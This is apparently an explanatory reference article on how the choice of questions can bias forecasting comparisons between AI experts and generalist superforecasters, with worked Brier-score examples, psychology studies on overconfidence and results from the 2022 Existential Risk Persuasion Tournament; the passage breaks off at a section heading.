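# Question selection bias in forecasting comparisons between AI experts and generalists

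## What is being compared, and where questions are chosen

Question selection bias is an error in comparisons between groups of forecasters, caused by the choice of questions. When a study finds that one group was more accurate, that result applies to the questions chosen for the study. Different questions might have put the other group ahead.

Governments, companies and researchers want forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do and how widely people will use them, but there is a dispute over whether to ask AI experts or generalists, who have strong records of prediction across many subjects but may never have trained a model. AI experts know the field's methods and people but may be too optimistic about its progress. Generalists know how often promised breakthroughs arrive late, so they may underestimate how soon AI will advance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario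 Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls knowing which type of forecaster best predicts AI progress "a key input" for weighing longer-range forecasts, which nobody can check yet.

Neither group is sharply defined. Here, an AI expert is anyone a study's organisers recruited for knowledge of AI, and a generalist is anyone they recruited for general forecasting skill. The best-documented generalists are the superforecasters, a term from the Good Judgment Project. This team, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how thousands of online volunteers put probabilities on hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events less than a year away. Each year the project named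 its top 2% superforecasters. About 70% of them kept the title the following year, so luck cannot explain most of their success.

"AI expert" covers a more mixed group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a monthly forecasting survey, includes 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Most of them do not build the latest models, and only 20 of the industry employees worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

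Nobody can score a forecast until the question resolves, meaning that someone determines the answer using criteria the organisers fixed in advance. For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better.

An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

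A forecaster's Brier score depends on the questions as well as on the forecaster's skill. Someone who says 80% every time and is right 80% of the time averages 0.16, while someone who says 93% and is right 93% of the time averages about 0.065. (The IARPA tournament used an older version of the score that doubles these numbers.) Both judged their uncertainty perfectly, and the second may have the better, lower score only because the questions were easier. A fair comparison should therefore at least use the same questions for both groups.

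The question set is the group of questions on which organisers score the experts and generalists. The target population is all the questions about AI that a person has in mind when claiming that one group is more accurate. The gap is the generalists' average Brier score minus the experts', so a positive gap means the experts did better. If the gap is 0.03 on the question set but would be −0.01 across the target population, organisers who generalise from the question set will wrongly conclude that the experts are more accurate. If the way of choosing questions caused this difference of 0.04, the difference is the question selection bias.

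A small random sample from the target population could be off by as much, but that error would be sampling noise, which shrinks as questions are added. Adding questions chosen in the same lopsided way does not reduce selection bias, and only narrows the margin of error around the same wrong estimate. Because nobody can list every question about AI, researchers cannot measure this bias directly and have to look for evidence in how questions enter the set and how they drop out.

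### From a topic to a score

Murphy and colleagues ask their panel, among other questions, what share of US work hours generative AI will assist by 2030. That question came from a broader topic, AI and work. They draw topics from their advisers and panellists, academic papers, policy reports, prediction platforms and the public writings of leading AI figures. Another organiser might have chosen mathematics or electricity from the same sources. Topics close to AI research probably help AI experts, who know which results to believe. People practised in using base rates (how often similar things have happened before) have a better chance when the answer depends on office habits or a legislature's calendar, though an economist who studies AI might dispute that.

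A topic needs a measurable indicator before it can have an answer. Here the indicator is an estimate of hours worked with AI's help. It could have been private investment in AI or a model's score on a test of office tasks. The choice matters because test scores can rise sharply in a year while working habits change slowly. An expert who correctly predicts the rise in scores, but wrongly assumes that offices will adopt AI immediately, would be right on a question about test scores and wrong on one about hours.

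Good indicators are also scarce. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes" as one reason why tournaments are poorly suited to the largest risks. Organisers ask about quantities that someone already measures, and those measures can be incomplete. The investment series that the panel uses, for instance, leaves out spending by publicly traded companies and firms' internal research, so forecasters have to predict investment without them. That may suit generalists who are experienced at reading resolution criteria. The median superforecaster on the panel spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert.

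The question writer next chooses a threshold and a deadline. The panel avoids thresholds on this question by asking for percentiles, but a tournament of yes-or-no questions needs them. Suppose AI experts centre their forecasts on 20% of hours and generalists on 12%, and the true figure turns out to be 15%. "Will it reach 10%?" resolves yes, and the experts score better because they gave yes a higher probability. "Will it reach 18%?" resolves no, and the generalists score better because they gave yes a lower probability. Both groups hold the same beliefs in each case, so the question writer's choice of threshold determines which group scores better.

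Shorter deadlines similarly tend to favor the more cautious group, which in AI has usually been the generalists, because a forecast of no change usually does better when the deadline is near. Questions about rare events have the same effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a report on its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a mechanical no-change rule did well partly because so many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

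Organisers then screen the drafts. According to a superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed, IARPA chose questions so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. The motive is innocent, since questions with obvious answers reveal little about skill. But someone has to decide what is reasonable, and throwing out questions that one side finds obvious removes that side's easiest points. Suppose AI experts put 97% on a model passing some test by the end of the year, generalists put 75% on it, and a screener who agrees with the experts throws the question out as too easy. If the model passes, the experts have lost a question on which they would have scored 0.001 against the generalists' 0.063. A screener who agrees with the generalists that a scenario is far-fetched, and drops the question, puts the generalists at the same disadvantage.

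Some questions pass screening but later prove ambiguous. The panel's question on work hours gave a historical baseline of 2%, from an early version of a research paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. This revision roughly doubled the baseline with no change in how people worked. An organiser might keep the old method, adopt the new one or void the question, and the new method would help forecasters who had predicted high values.

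Dropping ambiguous questions probably biases the comparison against the experts. When nothing happens, the answer is clearly no. Disputes arise when something partly happens, such as when a system passes most of a test or a company announces a result that outsiders cannot confirm. Voiding disputed questions therefore tends to remove cases in which the people who expected change were at least partly right, and in AI those people have more often been the experts.

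Finally, forecasts are sometimes scored before every question has resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute had outcomes for 38 of its tournament's 172 questions when it published that report. The problem is worst for questions of the form "will this happen by 2030?", because they can resolve yes on any day but can resolve no only at the deadline. Suppose there are ten such questions, and three have already happened while the other seven never will. A bold forecaster gave all ten a 90% chance, and a cautious one gave them 30%. On the three resolved questions, the bold forecaster's average score is 0.01 and the cautious one's is 0.49, where lower is better. Once all ten have resolved in 2030, the bold forecaster's average will be 0.57 and the cautious one's 0.21. Early scoring of this kind favors whichever group expects more to happen. If the early resolutions instead come from questions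 with short deadlines on which little changed, it favors the group that expects less.

The people who select questions can bias a comparison without wanting either group to win. For example, an organiser might sensibly choose a benchmark because its scores are public, or void a question because two careful readers resolve it differently.

### Superforecasters and intelligence analysts

The belief that generalists beat experts is older than the argument about AI and came from geopolitics. Its best-known support is the claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified material. The figure became public in November 2013, when David Ignatius reported it in his Washington Post column, *More Chatter Than Needed*, citing an unnamed participant in the project. Other papers repeated it, including The Washington Times (2014).

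technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, went looking for the evidence behind it. (Arb is a research consultancy; the other two are forum names.) The source that people cite is an unpublished paper of 2015 by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. It does contain a large gap, 34.7% over 139 questions, from a score of 0.23 for the analysts to 0.15 for the Good Judgment Project. The two scores come from different machinery, though. The analysts traded in an internal prediction market, where participants buy and sell shares in outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. The project's figure came from an algorithm that weighted volunteers by their past accuracy, among other things, and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. The researchers selected that algorithm after the fact, although they replied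 that several of their others came within 2% of it.

The gap shrinks in like-for-like comparisons. When the volunteers also traded in a market, they did about as well as the analysts. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), by Arb's Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, puts the volunteers' edge at 10%, which was not statistically significant. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. The volunteer pool also mixed superforecasters with ordinary participants, as Good Judgment, the company that continues the project's work, has confirmed.

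In *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, two of its executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, add that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed and been scored when Ignatius's column appeared, so his informant had not seen the finished study. They instead offer the indirect argument that a market of superforecasters alone did about as well in the following year as the algorithm, which had beaten the analysts the year before. But the two comparisons use different years' questions. Combining them assumes that relative accuracy carries over from one question set to the next, which selection bias puts in doubt.

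The tournament ran 161 questions that year, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler do not know which 139 of them the analysts also received. On the published averages, the analysts would have had to lead by about half a point per question on the other 22 to draw level, which is more than twice their own average score. The missing questions could therefore have changed the size of the gap but are unlikely to have reversed it. A more serious weakness is that the analysts may not have been experts on the questions they answered. Christian Ruhl pointed out in a comment that analysts specialise, while the questions covered many subjects, so an analyst who studies politics in the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the rouble. Outsiders do not know how often the market's traders were experts on the question they were forecasting.

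The reviewers were 99% confident that forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but beyond this one study they found surprisingly few that compared forecasters with experts. In several of those, the experts had aims besides accuracy or were too few to form a good crowd. Only one, also unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters led by about 3%. IFP reports the same margin for a project covering 217 questions on infectious disease, in which people who were both experts and experienced forecasters did best. The "dilettantes" in Tetlock's 2005 book, whom many readers remember as beating the experts, were specialists working outside their precise area.

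With evidence this thin, the choice of examples can favour either the forecasters or the experts. IFP notes that users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, beat a panel of experts at predicting American COVID-19 cases and deaths. But Metaculus users didn't give a Russian invasion of Ukraine more than even odds until mid-February 2022, though US intelligence had been warning of one since early December 2021.

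technicalities and colleagues suspected, at 40% confidence, that a field as complex as machine learning might reward expertise more than politics does. An early test seemed to agree. In a contest that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt followed from 2021 to 2023, superforecasters on the Hypermind platform underestimated progress by the widest margins, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, while Steinhardt's own forecasts were among the best calibrated. So were those of the Metaculus crowd, which is open to anyone. The contest was about benchmark scores.

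## How the mix of questions can reverse a ranking

Suppose AI experts and generalists answer the same questions. Some are benchmark questions, about the score AI systems will reach on a standard test. The others are diffusion questions, about how widely people will use AI or how that use will affect work, revenue or society. Suppose also that the experts average a Brier score of 0.20 on the benchmark questions and the generalists average 0.30, while on the diffusion questions the experts average 0.16 and the generalists 0.10. Each group leads on one type, so the overall winner depends on how many questions of each type the organisers asked.

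The gap, which is positive when the experts do better, is +0.10 on benchmark questions and −0.06 on diffusion questions. If benchmark questions make up a share b of the set, the overall gap is

0.10b − 0.06(1 − b) = 0.16b − 0.06

and it reaches zero at b = 0.375. In a set of 80 questions, 30 on benchmarks and 50 on diffusion produce a tie. Swap one diffusion question for a benchmark question, and the experts win.

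| Share of benchmark questions | Experts' score | Generalists' score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.168 | 0.140 | −0.028 |
| 37.5% | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.184 | 0.220 | +0.036 |
| 80% | 0.192 | 0.260 | +0.068 |

With more than two types, the overall gap is still a weighted sum:

overall gap = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Here each g is the gap on one type of question and each w is that type's share of the set. The ranking can reverse only if some gaps are positive and others are negative. If the experts lead on every type, no mix of those types can put the generalists ahead, though the mix can make the lead look larger or smaller.

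The same sum gives the size of the selection bias. Suppose the target population is all AI questions, and 25% of them are benchmark questions. The true gap would be −0.02, a small lead for the generalists. A set with 60% benchmark questions gives +0.036, so the bias is 0.056. This assumes that the organisers measured the gap correctly within each type. A lopsided choice of thresholds or deadlines would distort those gaps too, and correcting the shares of each type would not fix that.

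Questions differ more than forecasters do. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), a study of seven language models, attributes 85.2% of the variation in their Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. But most of that 85.2% would not affect a ranking, because a question that is equally hard for experts and generalists raises both groups' scores by the same amount and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Only questions that are harder for one group than for the other can change the gap, and in that study their effect would be part of the remaining 14%, mixed with noise.

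The share of questions on each topic often depends on where the organisers happened to find them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) looked at ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing comparison of AI systems with human forecasters. Of 6,402 questions, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts, while 259 concerned science and technology. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions, mostly from news articles. They sorted the results into twelve topics, none of which was AI.

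Scoring rules can change the mix again after everyone has answered, by giving some types of question more weight. ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from datasets. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's scoring code, the overall score is a plain average of the scores on the two parts. The superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions therefore count as much as their 521 dataset questions, so each market question has about nine times the weight of a dataset question. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, reports in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that superforecasters lead the AI systems comfortably on market questions, so the equal split probably helps the superforecasters. Counting every question equally would give market questions about 10% of the weight instead of 50%, and it is hard to call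 either figure wrong without saying what the score is for.

### When change is rare

Events happen more often in some types of question than in others, and this alone can decide who wins. Take a forecaster who gives the same probability q to every question, in a set where a fraction f of the events happen. The average Brier score is

f(1 − q)² + (1 − f)q² = q² + f(1 − 2q)

If a fraction f of the events happen, someone who always says 5% scores 0.0025 + 0.9f, and someone who always says 20% scores 0.04 + 0.6f. The two scores are equal when f is 12.5%, because the tie between two constant forecasts always falls halfway between them. The 5% forecaster wins if f is lower, and the 20% forecaster wins if it is higher. In a set of 100 questions, a change from 12 events to 13 reverses the ranking.

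Neither of these forecasters knows anything about any particular question, so the comparison only shows whose number is closer to the set's base rate. The question writer has a lot of control over that base rate. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No. An organiser who wrote many such questions about AI companies and regulators would probably favour the generalists, and would test little besides whether forecasters apply that rule of thumb.

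A general lean towards Yes or No has a similar effect on the scores of real forecasters, who vary their answers. If someone's probabilities average d above the share of events that happened, lowering all of them by d would cut the average Brier score by d². In the set that Bosse and colleagues generated, 29.1% of questions resolved Yes, close to the share on Metaculus of about 30%. The five combinations of AI models they tested gave average probabilities between 37% and 42%. Lowering each combination's probabilities by its average excess would therefore have improved its score by roughly 0.006 to 0.016. The gap between the best model and the second best was 0.015.

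Skill also has little effect on scores for questions about rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster knows exactly which rare events will happen but answers 50% on every even-odds question, and averages 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but lowers the score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15, and wins with a lower average of about 0.10. So an AI expert who foresaw every unlikely breakthrough could finish behind a generalist who was somewhat better on the even-odds questions, even though the set contains equal numbers of both kinds.

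Organisers could avoid having too many easy Noes by choosing questions whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, but this can penalise forecasters for being well informed. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) calculates the effect for simulated worlds, where researchers can rerun events to estimate their true probabilities. Suppose the candidate events happen 20% of the time on average, but organisers select an evenly spread set, which happen 50% of the time on average. A forecaster who knows the original 20% but not about the selection, and so predicts 20% each time, scores 0.173 worse than someone who knows each true probability. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% scores only 0.083 worse.

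The effect was much smaller in the project's own data. Its question set, drawn from a strategy game, had too many questions with middling probabilities. Reweighting 750 questions to correct this moved the average excess score of 24 AI models only from 0.141 to 0.143 and hardly changed their ranking. But the mix of questions affects a ranking most when the competitors' forecasts lean in different directions, as those of AI experts and superforecasters often do, and the 24 models may well lean the same way.

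### Counting answers before the deadline

Scoring a tournament early usually biases it the other way, and can give one of two equally accurate forecasters a large lead. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen by the end of 2030, and 40 of the events eventually do. One forecaster gives every question 60% and another gives every question 20%. The actual rate, 40%, is halfway between them, so they tie:

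- 60% forecaster: 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.28
- 20% forecaster: 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.28

Questions can normally resolve early only if the answer is Yes, so a count of resolved questions in 2027 will include only Yes answers. On those questions, the first forecaster averages 0.16 and the second 0.64.

Waiting for more questions to resolve before the deadline doesn't help, because the averages are 0.16 and 0.64 whether five events have happened or all 40 have. At the deadline, the other 60 questions all resolve No and the whole lead disappears.

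A question's wording can change whether the early answer is Yes or No. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so before then only a No was possible. A question about whether today's best AI model will still hold some record in 2030 works the same way. Whether the early answer is Yes or No, it comes from a case in which something changed, so counting early answers helps the people who expected change.

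Paleka and colleagues found this problem in tests of language models on past questions. In one dataset, which included only questions resolved by a certain date, at least 3.8% had resolved before their deadlines. In another, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that the question had already resolved. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the scoring date. In a tournament with long deadlines, that rule would remove the early Yeses and leave only questions with short deadlines, on which cautious forecasters tend to do well. This removes one distortion, but the remaining questions still cannot represent the long-range ones.

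### Many questions, one cause

A set with many questions can contain very little evidence. If a new training method raises AI systems' scores in mathematics, it will probably raise them in coding and science too, and forecasters who expected fast progress will be right about all three together. Statisticians describe this with an effective number of questions. If the gaps on n questions are equally variable, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then

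effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If questions are independent, the variance of the average gap is the variance of a single gap divided by n. A correlation of ρ between the gaps multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so n correlated questions carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Four benchmark questions with a correlation of 0.7 are therefore equivalent to 4 / 3.1, or about 1.3, independent questions. Forty would be equivalent to about 1.4, and adding more could never raise the figure above 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43.

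Correlation between questions makes the average gap much less precise. If the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.30, the average over four independent questions has a standard error of 0.15. With a correlation of 0.7, the standard error rises to 0.26, more than twice the experts' advantage on benchmarks in the invented case.

Correlation between questions does not favour either group in advance, because the common cause could turn out to help either one, but it makes luck easier to mistake for skill. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 who has to answer many questions about American politics and the economy in 2025. An honest forecaster would estimate each probability under both possible election results and average the two. A gambler can instead assume that one candidate will win and answer every question accordingly. Half the gamblers will then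 do extremely well, and one of them will probably rank first. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted that he chose his answers to maximise his chance of winning.

Related questions can reverse the ranking of two groups even if no forecaster is gambling. If most AI experts expect rapid progress and most generalists don't, a tournament made up of related benchmarks is roughly a single test of that disagreement. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, with forecasts made at different times. Changing only the period in which the questions resolve isn't enough, because one event, such as an election, could still fall between all the forecasts and all the outcomes.

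Related questions also affect the weighted sum. An organiser who includes four popular coding benchmarks gives coding four times the weight of a topic with one indicator. Bosse and colleagues removed duplicates from their set for a similar reason and list independent outcomes among their aims. But removing duplicates only removes questions with similar wording, and questions on different subjects may still depend on the same cause.

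### What difficulty adjustment can repair

On open platforms, people choose which questions to answer. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) points out that this lets forecasters lower their Brier scores by choosing easier questions.

Suppose forecasters typically score 0.05 on easy questions and 0.25 on hard ones. An expert answers 80 hard questions and 20 easy ones, averaging 0.22 and 0.04. A generalist answers 20 hard ones and 80 easy ones, averaging 0.28 and 0.06. The expert is better on both types but has a worse overall score, 0.184 against the generalist's 0.104.

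The usual repair is to estimate how difficult each question was and subtract that from everyone's score on it. After this adjustment the expert averages −0.026 and the generalist +0.014, which restores the right order. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula that ForecastBench used for its leaderboard until March 2026:

adjusted score = Brier score − question's difficulty + average difficulty

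The last term only returns the scores to a familiar range. For dataset questions, ForecastBench estimates difficulty from the results of all the forecasting methods. For market questions, it uses the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due, according to *The copier line*. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) instead subtracts the competing systems' average score on each question.

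None of this helps when everyone has answered the same tilted set. The adjustment then subtracts the same difficulty from both groups' scores on every question:

(generalists' score − difficulty) − (experts' score − difficulty) = generalists' score − experts' score

The difficulty estimate cancels out of the gap, even if it is inaccurate. If 60% of the questions in the invented example are about benchmarks, the gap is +0.036 both before and after the adjustment.

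Some methods do change the gap. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* also divides by the spread of scores on each question, so questions on which forecasters differed widely count for less. These weights depend on how much forecasters differed, not on how common each type of question is in the target population, so they could reduce or increase the tilt.

Item response models, which come from educational testing, go further. They estimate an ability for each person along with a difficulty and a discrimination for each question, where discrimination means how sharply the question separates able people from less able ones. For questions with right and wrong answers, a standard version is

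chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the person's ability, d is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Forecasting versions replace the right answer with a score. Such a model can compare people who answered different questions, provided that enough of the questions overlap.

The simple version assumes that one ability explains performance on every question. That is false in the invented case, where experts are better at benchmarks and generalists at diffusion. If most of the questions concern benchmarks, the model's estimate of ability will mostly reflect skill at benchmarks. People with high estimates will then do worse on diffusion questions, so those questions will appear to discriminate poorly or even backwards. Test designers usually treat that as a sign that a question is faulty and remove it, which would increase the share of benchmark questions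 further. A model with a separate ability for each type of question avoids this mistake, but someone still has to decide how much each ability should count in the overall ranking.

The adjustment also fails when too little connects the questions that each group answered. If only experts answer the benchmark questions and only generalists answer the diffusion questions, subtracting each question's average leaves both groups with an average score of exactly zero. Nobody can tell whether the benchmark questions were hard or the experts were bad at them. The comparison needs a link between the two sets, such as a third group that answers both. ForecastBench depends on such links because its superforecasters answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024 and the newer AI systems have answered others. Good Judgment, a company with an interest in the result, accurately describes this comparison as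 "extrapolated, not head-to-head".

### Brunswik's cities and quizzes

The psychologist Egon Brunswik raised a similar problem in his own field. He complained that his colleagues sampled people carefully but generalised from whatever tasks they had invented. He proposed representative design, which means drawing the tasks, preferably at random, from the environment to which the results should apply. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes how he applied this to the perception of size. In a study he published in 1944, an experimenter accompanied a student on her daily routine over four weeks, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. This produced 180 situations that the experimenter had not chosen.

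The best-known test of the idea concerns overconfidence. In the standard experiment, people choose between two answers to each quiz question and say how confident they are, from 50% to 100%. Overconfidence is their average confidence minus the percentage they get right, and by 1990 many psychologists considered it an established human failing. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) suspected that it came from how the quiz questions were chosen.

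They argued that people answer such questions with cues that work most of the time. Someone asked which of two German cities is larger might choose the one with a football team in the top division. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 people, that cue was right 91% of the time when only one city of the pair had such a team. A person who relied on it and felt 91% confident would be perfectly calibrated over all those pairs. But quiz writers look for exceptions, so they are more likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, than whether Berlin or Rome is.

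To test this, the researchers gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz a 50-question general knowledge quiz from an earlier study. They also drew 25 of the 65 large West German cities at random and asked the students to compare the populations of the two cities in every pair, 300 pairs in all. A second experiment used 97 new students and a new sample of 21 cities.

| | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
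|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, quiz | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points |
| First experiment, random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |
| Second experiment, quiz | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 points |
| Second experiment, random city pairs | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 points |

Overconfidence almost disappeared when nobody had selected the questions. The change of subject does not seem to explain this, because the students were also overconfident about 50 city pairs that the researchers picked out as being as difficult as the quiz questions.

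Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky replied in 1992 that the quiz was simply harder. Psychologists already knew that people are more overconfident on hard questions, and the students had got 53% of the quiz right, compared with 72% of the city pairs. The matched city pairs were both hand-picked and hard, so they can't separate the effect of selection from that of difficulty. Griffin and Tversky also found overconfidence when people compared American states on subjects such as voting rates and got only about half the answers right.

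Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, tried to separate the two explanations with a larger collection of results. They compared 95 samples of participants who had answered selected questions with 35 samples who had answered randomly drawn ones. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but participants got 64% of the selected questions right and 72% of the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points for selected questions and 1 point for random ones. When they compared only hard sets of each kind, matched at 65% correct, overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 points for random ones.

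The matched comparison partly supports both sides. Selection made a difference even at equal difficulty, but random sampling did not remove overconfidence from hard sets. Harvey (1997) had already concluded that some overconfidence remained when questions were representative. Juslin and colleagues attributed much of the remainder to measurement. For instance, on a scale that starts at 50%, people who are 50% confident can only err upwards when reporting their confidence, which makes them look overconfident on the hardest questions.

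Their classification was also rough. They counted a set as selected if the original study did not describe how the questions were chosen, so some of those sets may have been fairly representative. That would make the true effect of selection larger than the one they measured.

Dhami and colleagues found that random sampling of questions strongly affected hindsight bias, people's tendency to believe afterwards that they would have known the answer. In one experiment, 14 of 20 participants showed the bias on selected questions and 3 of 20 on representative ones. Random sampling has mattered less in other areas. Studies of how people such as judges and doctors weigh evidence gave mixed results, and the few direct comparisons in perception research showed little or no difference. The quiz results therefore show that question selection can produce an apparent human failing, but not how much it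 would affect forecasts about AI.

In the 1991 experiments, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked the students after every 50 questions how many they thought they had got right. On average, the students underestimated by about one on the quiz and about nine on the random city pairs. They apparently knew from experience that quizzes contain trick questions and expected the city questions to be like that too. Superforecasters may have a similar sense of what questions tournaments usually include and how often the answer is No. This would help them in another tournament with the usual kind of questions, but it could mislead them on a random sample of questions about AI.

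## Tournament results: who wins depends on the subject

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts the same questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants. On the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the experts did better on AI and the superforecasters came closer on climate technology.

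About half the participants were superforecasters. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, one of a series of posts written with the institute, Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Those figures are probably reversed, because Hadshar elsewhere lists 88 superforecasters answering a single question about AI catastrophe. Only 30 AI experts answered that question. The other experts worked on nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general.

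The organisers had chosen the subjects by the time they began recruiting. Their notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, listed AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war, with deadlines less than three years, ten years and more than thirty years away. By the institute's count, the final list had 172 questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study that used the forecasts, counts 59, probably because many questions asked about the same quantity at several dates. For example, participants forecast the cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, which can be counted as one question or three.

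According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers wanted to learn whether people who are accurate about the next two years are also accurate about later decades, so they needed questions about quantities that would have a value in 2024, 2030 and 2050. Three of the AI questions closely match inputs to a model by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, of when the computing power to train a transformative AI system will become affordable. Because the funders worried about spreading dangerous information, the organisers left a question about engineered pathogens out of the main tournament.

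Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later joined mixed teams. They could revise their forecasts along the way. The institute promised prizes for accuracy on the questions due in 2024 and 2030. For later dates, it rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, because waiting for the answers was impractical.

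### Level overall, far apart on AI

The 38 resolved questions concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most accurate group of participants outperformed the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th. The difference was not statistically significant. Members of the public who answered the same questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

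In that comparison, experts forecast within their own fields, with AI researchers answering the AI questions and climate specialists the hydrogen ones, so the overall tie is weak evidence about AI experts in particular. The institute also reported the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three concerned the benchmarks MATH (high-school mathematics contest problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). The fourth was when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

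| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In every case, the experts gave the actual outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. Neither group did well, since even the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of only one-quarter.

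A lead this large can disappear in an overall score if AI makes up a small part of the question set. If the figures in the table are treated as yes-or-no forecasts of what happened, the average Brier scores are about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, a gap of 0.24. If these four were the only AI questions among the 38, the superforecasters could have matched the experts overall with a lead of 0.03 on each of the other 34. If ten of the questions were about AI and the experts led by 0.24 on all of them, the superforecasters would have needed a lead of 0.08 on each of the rest. The institute used standardised scores instead of Brier scores, so these numbers only illustrate the size of the effect.

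Questions on which the groups agreed would also have pulled the overall gap towards zero. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that experts and superforecasters gave similar answers wherever there was clear past data, as with global warming, and disagreed about things that had never happened. Quantities with a long record are also the easiest to write questions about and to resolve on time, so a tournament scored after three years will contain many questions that were unlikely to show a difference between the two groups.

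The Olympiad question asked for a date, so it could be counted in the 2025 results only because the event had already happened. Counting it early therefore favoured the experts. The benchmark questions asked for scores, which have a value on any date. Without the Olympiad question, the averages are 30.0% for the experts and 12.2% for the superforecasters, so early counting does not explain the experts' lead.

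It is harder to say how much evidence the four questions provide. Multiplying the four ratios makes the outcomes about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That assumes the questions are independent, but better language models would have raised all three benchmark scores and probably helped at the Olympiad too. If the four questions effectively counted as one, the ratio would be closer to 3. The experts' averages may also come from few people. Only five to nine AI experts answered each of the AI progress questions for which Hadshar gives numbers, here and in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023).

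### Where expecting change was a mistake

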